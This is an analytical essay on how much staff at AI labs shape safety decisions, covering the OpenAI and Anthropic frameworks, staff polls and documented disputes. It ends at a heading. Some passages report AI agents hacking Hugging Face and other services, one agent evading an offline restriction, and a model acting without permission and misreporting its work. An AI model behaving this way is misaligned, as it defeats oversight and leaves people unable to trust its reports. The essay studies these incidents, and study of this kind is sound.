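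Other insiders consider the danger real but manageable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI, which could help with the research. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also say stronger models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, but that the remaining failures can do more damage. Pachocki still considers a race towards AI that builds its own successors risky, and he favours voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

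Retellings have exaggerated the views of the optimists among Axios' anonymous sources. Mills wrote that some insiders believe researchers can fix the problem of control. Later that day, Wright wrote that they believe humanity will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it becomes. That claim is much stronger and easier to ridicule. An engineer might think the present faults are fixable without having a view on every possible AI.

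Some people want AI to advance quickly because they expect so much from it. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have promised that it will eliminate deadly diseases and speed up science. If they are right, each year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented, and someone who thinks the risk is small could reasonably oppose waiting. Fewer people think that AI systems might deserve the future more than humans do. The journalist Jasmine Sun met an insider who feared a future in which "the monkeys", meaning humans, were still in charge. Qureshi reports that Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, doesn't believe that most lab staff think this way.

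Most of the named people in this group are executives or have left their companies. Engineers who think their colleagues are exaggerating the danger have little reason to post about it, and reporters writing about alarm inside a lab have little reason to quote them. The shortage of such statements is weak evidence that few employees hold this view.

### The size of the risk and what to do about it

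Many public disagreements between insiders are not about the size of the risk. Hubinger and Coxon both fear a catastrophe, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger, according to SMARTmania. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and its safety committee in September 2026. At the time, he wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to permanently lose control of it, Axios reports.

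To decide whether a lab should pause, an employee needs to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the lab continues and the chance if it stops. Suppose two colleagues both put the chance at 10% if the lab continues. One thinks stopping would raise it to 12%, because less careful rivals would take the lead. The other thinks stopping would lower it to 6%, because rivals would slow down too. Both would answer "10%" in a survey, but the first would keep building and the second would call for a pause.

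Fear of rivals seems to be common at Anthropic. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they are afraid of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon, a critic, said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no other company would act as responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's employees, by contrast, had not fully absorbed what was at stake. The description of Anthropic is probably fair, at least for the people they worked with, since a critic and a colleague who stayed gave such similar accounts. Altman and Amodei apply the same reasoning to countries and argue that if the United States doesn't build superintelligence, China will.

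Irving disputes the premise. He told Reuters that the companies overestimate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. Whether he is right depends on how rivals would react, and employees can learn little about that from transcripts and test results. They therefore have much less of an advantage over outsiders on this question than on whether a model is dangerous, and may know no more than a newspaper reader about what a Chinese company or the US government would do next.

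People who think the risk of extinction is low don't always want fewer restraints. Gebru dismisses the extinction debate but wants the law to hold AI companies to account.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Insiders may sound more worried than the average employee for several reasons. People who already fear AI may join a lab to work on safety, so a safety team can be alarmed before it has tested anything. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, told Perrigo that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned. That could be because they know more, or because worried people choose to follow the risks. Reporters and interviewers also approach safety staff first.

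Hubinger's post gives investors a reason to hesitate, because in it a senior researcher says his company has no plan for controlling its future products. That makes it hard to see the post as fear marketing, which some observers called it because it came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares, Axios notes. A company might still gain from its employees' fears, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful. But the researchers who gave AI Impacts similar figures in 2022 mostly had no lab shares to promote.

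Other pressures keep worried people quiet. Harris said many of those who confided in Gladstone expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation at the nonprofit ControlAI, told the New York Times that people in the field had long avoided speaking too publicly for fear of seeming alarmist or extreme. Loyalty to colleagues may also discourage people from speaking, as may unvested share awards, many of which are large.

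An October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, appears to support the point about money. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents who had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting said they feared losing shares, and that 72% of all respondents said they would support a pause in developing AI capabilities. But the survey describes its respondents as AI workers, which could include people at thousands of companies, so its percentages shouldn't be read as measures of opinion at the frontier labs.

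Resignations can change a safety team's average estimate of the risk even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten people on a team of 100 put the risk at 50% and the other 90 put it at 5%. If the ten resign, the average falls from 9.5% to 5%, and the lab can truthfully report that its safety staff are less worried than before. The public may nevertheless hear more alarm from former employees, because the ten no longer have to fear dismissal.

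## Who decides, and where does staff judgement count?

A safety team's opinion affects a release only if someone has to ask for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their procedures for deciding, from test results, whether to release a model. At each company, one or two executives make the decision. Staff have more influence earlier, when they choose the tests, interpret the results and write the reports that the executives read.

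### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the April 2025 text, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but its news page, *Safety*, listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November.

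Before testing the model, OpenAI's staff set the scores that would suggest it has crossed a threshold. They start with automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people read them. A tester could note there, for instance, that the model seemed to be underperforming on purpose. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as attacks by human experts.

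If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, with evidence that each one works and an estimate of the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, further testing or different conditions.

It is less clear which staff do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. In February 2026, the company had named Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic, as its new Head of Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The framework doesn't name the team that must run the tests, so OpenAI can reorganise the work without changing its rules.

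The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members to one-year terms. It appoints the chair too, who settles disagreements within the group. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that the leadership may decide without it. A member who thinks a model is unsafe can therefore be overruled by the chair, then by the chief executive, and then lose their seat. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but does not promise to document the views of members who disagreed.

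OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general got the company to agree that the committee could halt a release. This veto belongs to directors, who depend largely on management to tell them what the tests found. Other employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive.

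OpenAI followed this framework with Astra, a model it was testing in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, based on several days of test results and "expert assessments". Somebody had to judge how much doubt was too much, because a test score can't settle that. Later that month Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that teams couldn't proceed until their training runs met new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

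OpenAI designated Astra a Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. For a model with Critical hacking ability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the April 2025 text doesn't define that standard, so an employee who thought Astra's safeguards were too weak could not have cited it as proof. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of that text, made a similar complaint about the safeguards in general. It argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't stated how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

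OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, is slightly more useful to staff. It commits the company to recording why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Employees who are allowed to read this record could use it to challenge the company's decision if they see one of those conditions arise.

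### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the main document is a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. A new model doesn't need its own Risk Report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, to that post in 2024.

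Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, then ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and the colleagues' comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic, to choose a majority of the company's directors.

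This is the closest either company comes to recorded dissent. An Anthropic researcher who objects in writing can expect the objection to reach people the chief executive doesn't manage. But it reaches them after the decision, and the policy doesn't oblige anyone to answer it. The drafters may also use the comments to revise the report, and the board might then read the improved text without realising how strongly someone had disagreed.

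The board and the Trust must approve a report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026 the Trust can also demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust's power to choose directors could matter more than either of these, though sceptics have long doubted that it would use that power against the company. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards when a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but doesn't require the board to approve this first.

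Anthropic used to promise the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. Since July it has promised the full report only to "at least 200" employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Two hundred is under 4% of the staff it had in September. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The policy relies on the employees who get the full report to speak up if the public version leaves out too much, so the company chooses who can check its redactions.

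Nobody below the leadership has a veto at either company. The Responsible Scaling Officer may have one over Anthropic's chief executive, since the policy requires the two to decide together and doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. But a founder who holds that post is part of the leadership. Specialists could refuse to sign a draft they think is wrong, which might delay a release, but a manager could give the draft to someone else.

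### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three labs have published less about who decides. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company can release a model that has reached a dangerous threshold only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Staff write it, and the company decides which body is appropriate.

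Under Meta's 2025 framework, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with specialists from other fields where needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework assigns each identified risk to an "owner" inside the company, which would give one employee a clear responsibility but not the authority to stop a launch. None of the three frameworks describes a way to record an objection and send it to the board.

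### Polls of Anthropic's staff

Staff opinion has sometimes been the test of whether a model crossed a safety threshold. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. No benchmark measures that ability directly, so the company asked employees who had used the model whether it had crossed the threshold.

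The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports a poll of seven researchers, all of whom said the model could not completely automate the work of a junior machine learning researcher. One thought it had roughly doubled their productivity, and most of the others estimated gains of 15% to 40%. Anthropic used the poll alongside automated tests, which also suggested that the model was below the threshold.

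In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of those tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule the threshold out. According to the system card, Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a poll of 16 employees. The question had also changed, to whether the model, with better tools built around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The card reports the result as none out of 16. Five people had first given answers that pointed towards yes, but when Anthropic followed up, all five said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection.

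These five may well have misread the question, which is hard to interpret. But following up with just the people who gave worrying answers can only lower the count. Some of the 11 who said no may have misread the question too, for instance by imagining an experienced researcher rather than a new one. Anthropic would have needed to question all 16 again to find out. In an update that month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

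In April 2026, Anthropic polled 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't do so this time. It decided the model was below the threshold mainly because, in daily use, the model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers.

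The threshold had changed by then. Since February, it is met only if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Even a unanimous yes about entry-level researchers would not have met the new definition.

Polls this small have a large margin of error. Even if Anthropic had picked its 16 people at random, a result of none out of 16 could still occur if about 17% of their colleagues thought the opposite. For none out of seven, the figure is about 35%. The majority can also be wrong. If one engineer has built tools that let the model do a junior's job, that engineer's yes is better evidence than 15 noes from people who have never tried.

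The respondents presumably also own shares in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to say no, since a yes could have brought extra safety work and a later release. But a model that can do a researcher's job is an extremely valuable product, so a shareholder might also enjoy saying yes. Pride is another reason to say no, because few people like to say that a machine could replace the colleagues they train. It isn't obvious which way the total bias goes, and it could change with the question. Asking whether the model is impressive raises different interests from asking whether it must be delayed, even when both answers depend on the same facts.

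People can also be wrong about their own work without any motive. In a 2025 experiment, METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using them. Newer tools are much better, but the result is a reason to distrust the productivity estimates in system cards. Anthropic could make its polls more convincing by having an outsider run them anonymously, fixing the question in advance and following up on every answer.

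### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. The promise didn't depend on what anyone else did, but it was never quite absolute. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stricter safeguards than the company could put in place immediately.

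Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps a duty to delay only for models that cross the new research threshold, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument, it must match them. Neither duty applies if even one competitor without a strong safety argument is level with Anthropic. A later revision added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

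In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. The research organisation RAND has described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Kaplan told *Time* magazine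 that it wouldn't have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read a draft, told *Time* that the change was evidence that society isn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He welcomed the plan for public risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would set a company back, and the new version releases Anthropic from the promise when competition is closest and stopping would set it back most.

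Anthropic's argument is strongest if a pause would only let a worse developer take the lead. It is weaker if other labs would have felt pressure to follow. Anthropic says other labs did follow its first policy, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting similar frameworks within months.

The new rule changes what employees have to prove. Under the old rule, a researcher could argue that a model had crossed a threshold and that a required safeguard was missing. Staff were well placed to establish both from information inside the company. Under the new rule, the researcher must also show how advanced and how careful competitors are, which depends on information from outside the company. Otherwise the argument is over whether the model's benefits justify its risks, which the policy leaves to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide.

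Precise rules also make small breaches visible. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days later than its policy allowed. No one could have identified that breach if the policy had only required testing "regularly". Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six, arguing that the deadline had encouraged rushed work. The reason is sensible, but the extension also shows how a company can respond to a breach by changing the rule. Executives propose changes to the policy and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Other staff have no formal role. Anthropic revised version 3.0 of the policy four times in under five months.

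The new policy does give staff other commitments to cite. Anthropic must keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, or disclose noteworthy changes. It must also share its safety goals with all full-time employees and admit when it misses them. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether it followed its procedures. An employee can therefore still prove that the company skipped a step, but if the company took every step, it will be harder to prove that its decision to go ahead broke the policy. Even a clear breach of the policy isn't necessarily illegal, because Anthropic meets California's law through a separate compliance framework.

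### What the EU Code asks

The European Union's Code of Practice is unusual in addressing how a lab treats its own risk staff. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture listed in the Code is that staff can openly challenge decisions about systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Another is that the people who assess these risks are independent enough, and have the right incentives, to judge them without bias and discourage excessive risk-taking. The Code also calls for companies to make someone responsible for checking that risk management works and reporting on this to the board.

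These are examples of a healthy culture rather than separate duties, so a company could argue that it complies without meeting every one. The Code doesn't give risk staff a veto or address whether someone paid mostly in shares has the right incentives. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the Code, has sections on responsibilities and incidents but none on challenging a decision or on the independence of risk staff. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

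Another sign on the Code's list is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk. A lab could run such a survey in a week, and the results would show regulators whether the people who write its risk reports feel free to disagree with the people who approve them.

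## When have staff objections changed a decision?

Employees can object to a decision even without a vote on it, but it is hard to prove that an objection changed the outcome. Staff must have objected before the decision, leadership must have changed course, and nothing else, such as a bad test result or a threat from a regulator, should explain the change equally well. Very few documented disputes meet all three conditions. Most of the well-reported disputes happened at OpenAI, and staff usually lost.

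### The computing power promised to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control superintelligence. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the team needed a lot of it for its more ambitious experiments.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

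It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise because, according to one of Kahn's sources, the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the compute in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI wasn't yet behind when it disbanded the team in May 2024 and reassigned its members, about 25 people. The refused requests are better evidence of how little influence the team had, because they don't depend on what the 20% meant.

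The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortages got worse after Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, lost his influence in November 2023. He had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, and a staff revolt then helped bring Altman back. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, Sutskever couldn't get the team the compute it wanted even as a co-founder with a seat on the board.

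OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. After Leike resigned and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to focus on testing models in development rather than on theories about future ones. That may explain why the team's requests had a low priority, but they don't mention the 20% in the reply as Kahn quotes it. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to fold the team's work into its wider research.

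### Shortened tests

In 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had one week to test GPT-4o because the leadership had already set a launch date in May. Employees complained about the date, but OpenAI kept it. One of them told the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

The employees were complaining about the procedure. They expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody has shown that longer tests would have changed the result. A representative of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had anticipated the problem and agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. So the testers had some influence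 over which version OpenAI released, but not over the release date.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The Preparedness representative said the team's reaction had been "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

That commitment doesn't seem to have lasted a year. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, for safety tests, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, includes insiders' reports that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months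 into the old six-month period, and that OpenAI had run tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. A test lasting a few days could easily miss an ability that previously took two months to find.

It isn't clear whether the testers had objected inside the company before they spoke to a reporter. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. The framework's automated tests can be quick, so a shorter test isn't always weaker. Still, there is no sign that the testers' complaints led OpenAI to give them more time.

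### The debate before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

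OpenAI said it refers a user to the police only if there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning in this case (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). It also told the Journal that needless police involvement can distress individuals and families. Altman later apologised to the town in a letter.

Accounts of the case differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026) wrote that the dozen staffers debated alerting the authorities and "ultimately decided not to", which suggests the employees made the choice. The Journal reported that some employees wanted to call the police and leaders overruled them. The Journal broke the story and spoke to people familiar with the debate, so its version is more reliable. If it is right, staff identified a specific danger months before anyone was hurt and took it to people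 who could act.

A call might not have prevented the shooting, since the local police already knew the suspect, had visited the home several times and had temporarily removed guns from it. No one outside OpenAI knows how many other users its employees wanted to report. Ignoring the employees looks like a terrible mistake if they wanted to report five users that year, but OpenAI's threshold is easier to defend if they wanted to report thousands, nearly all of them harmless.

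### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT's adult mode

The clearest success for staff was small. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. This account comes from Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

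In this case, staff took a specific warning to the person who could decide, and this led directly to the delay, despite outside pressure to launch sooner. Anthropic's written policy at the time also supported the staff. It required the company to add safeguards, weaken the model or postpone its release if the model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make such weapons.

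This example has limits as evidence. The story makes Anthropic look good, and Amodei himself told Bloomberg how "painful" the delay was. The test results were also what the company would have hoped for, so he never had to choose between a long delay and a dangerous release. The extra testing lasted about a week, as long as the entire GPT-4o testing period that OpenAI's staff had complained about.

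OpenAI's staff had a partial success in March 2026. Altman had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would get an erotic "adult mode". OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely after pushback from employees, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature. The feature's age check also mistook about 12% of minors for adults, The Decoder reports. At that rate, it would have misjudged around 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly under-age users.

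OpenAI was also cutting back for commercial reasons. It shut down its video app, Sora, the same week, and Business Today reports that the company was refocusing more broadly on its main products. The feature probably failed partly because of the employees' objections, but it might well have failed without them.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI began restricting its research as soon as it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, says the largest planned run stayed on hold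 until 28 August.

OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. It doesn't mention the calls for a pause from lab staff that Isaac and Conger reported.

OpenAI also faced pressure from outside. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models behind the attack might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own rules required a pause. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law, and a senator demanded details of its security practices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fortune (2026) also reported that the agents had hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named. OpenAI told the White House in advance that it planned to delay Astra. A White House official described this as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model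 citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's actions look more like a response to a security failure than a concession to its employees. Workers had urged a pause in developing more powerful AI, but OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems, expanded its monitoring and restarted the big training run once it had met the new requirements. Staff pressure may still have made the pause longer or the requirements stricter, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows this.

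The evidence is better for an earlier warning, the emails two OpenAI employees sent executives before the break-in, saying that the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly. OpenAI didn't close this gap until August, after the break-in, when it made monitoring compulsory for training and evaluations involving tools. The requirement covers all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model OpenAI had released at the time of the break-in. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

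The new rules give some employees more direct power. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. The system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the teams missed the deadline by about two hours.

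OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further safeguards. As in August, an incident just before the pause is the most obvious explanation for it.

Altman was also responding to his staff by then. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that in early September, days after Coxon's resignation, he told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could slow its development, perhaps together with other labs. But his chief scientist, Pachocki, already favoured slowdowns, so worried employees had a senior ally.

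### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety team had found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said that a model that gives up less easily on hard tasks is more useful, but may be more likely to go beyond what the user has authorised.

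The safety team's findings mattered, but nobody has reported that an executive wanted to launch the model anyway. If everyone agreed after seeing the results, the case is evidence that staff influence releases through the tests they run, but it doesn't show whether they could stop a release that the leadership wanted.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers may not want an assistant that misreports its own work, and OpenAI had only begun releasing its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model to date", but Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI would have found it awkward to defend another model that tended to overstep.

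### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

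Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the delay. If so, the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses doesn't apply here. Staff could then have had more influence on the decision, but his statement isn't evidence that they did.

Amodei's essay appeared six days after Axios reported on employees' fears about unreleased models. As Mills notes, Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to pretraining in the Axios article. Assuming that this was the same delay, the article can't have caused it. The internal debates that Mills describes, some of them about whether to train new models at all, must have begun earlier and could have contributed.

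Amodei had also been calling for the whole industry to slow down since September, and a delay that set Anthropic back made that call more credible. Six weeks is substantial because, by his account, the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times its "hands are forced" in ways that are not obvious. Outsiders can't tell which happened here.

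In the same essay, Amodei describes another way researchers influence labs. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi worries that some candidates name a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Still, a lab that struggles to hire has a reason to care what researchers want, even if none of its own staff have objected.

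### Disputes that never become public

Employees who lose a dispute sometimes tell a reporter, but those who win have little reason to, and executives rarely announce that their staff corrected them. If staff won 50 of 100 disputes, and the press heard about one in five of the losses but only one in 50 of the wins, the public would know of ten losses and one win, and would conclude that objecting is nearly useless.

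Outsiders usually need an internal record to learn that staff objections changed a decision. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages. When nobody shares such messages, outsiders can mistake a similar retreat for an ordinary change of plan.

Some bias runs in the other direction. Companies like to publicise delays that make them look responsible, which may be why the story of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is known. Disasters also affect which disputes become public. Without the shooting, the public would probably never have heard about the Tumbler Ridge debate or the employees who lost it.

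Collections of cases can't correct for this. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, relying on public sources for all of them. All six people it names got some change at their company, but this doesn't show how often warnings succeed, because people whose warnings achieved nothing are less likely to become known. Several of the six worked on products such as Tesla's cars rather than on frontier models. Six of the 16 anonymous cases are from OpenAI and five are from xAI. Disputes at Google DeepMind may be rarer, or its staff may talk to reporters less.

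Concerns that nobody voices are the hardest to count. According to The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), engineers often recognised ethical risks in the systems they built but lacked the authority or support to act on them. The university's researchers interviewed engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research organisations. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The study wasn't about frontier labs, whose safety staff have more explicit permission to look for problems, but engineers outside a lab's safety team may be in a similar position to those interviewed.

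### What the successful objections have in common

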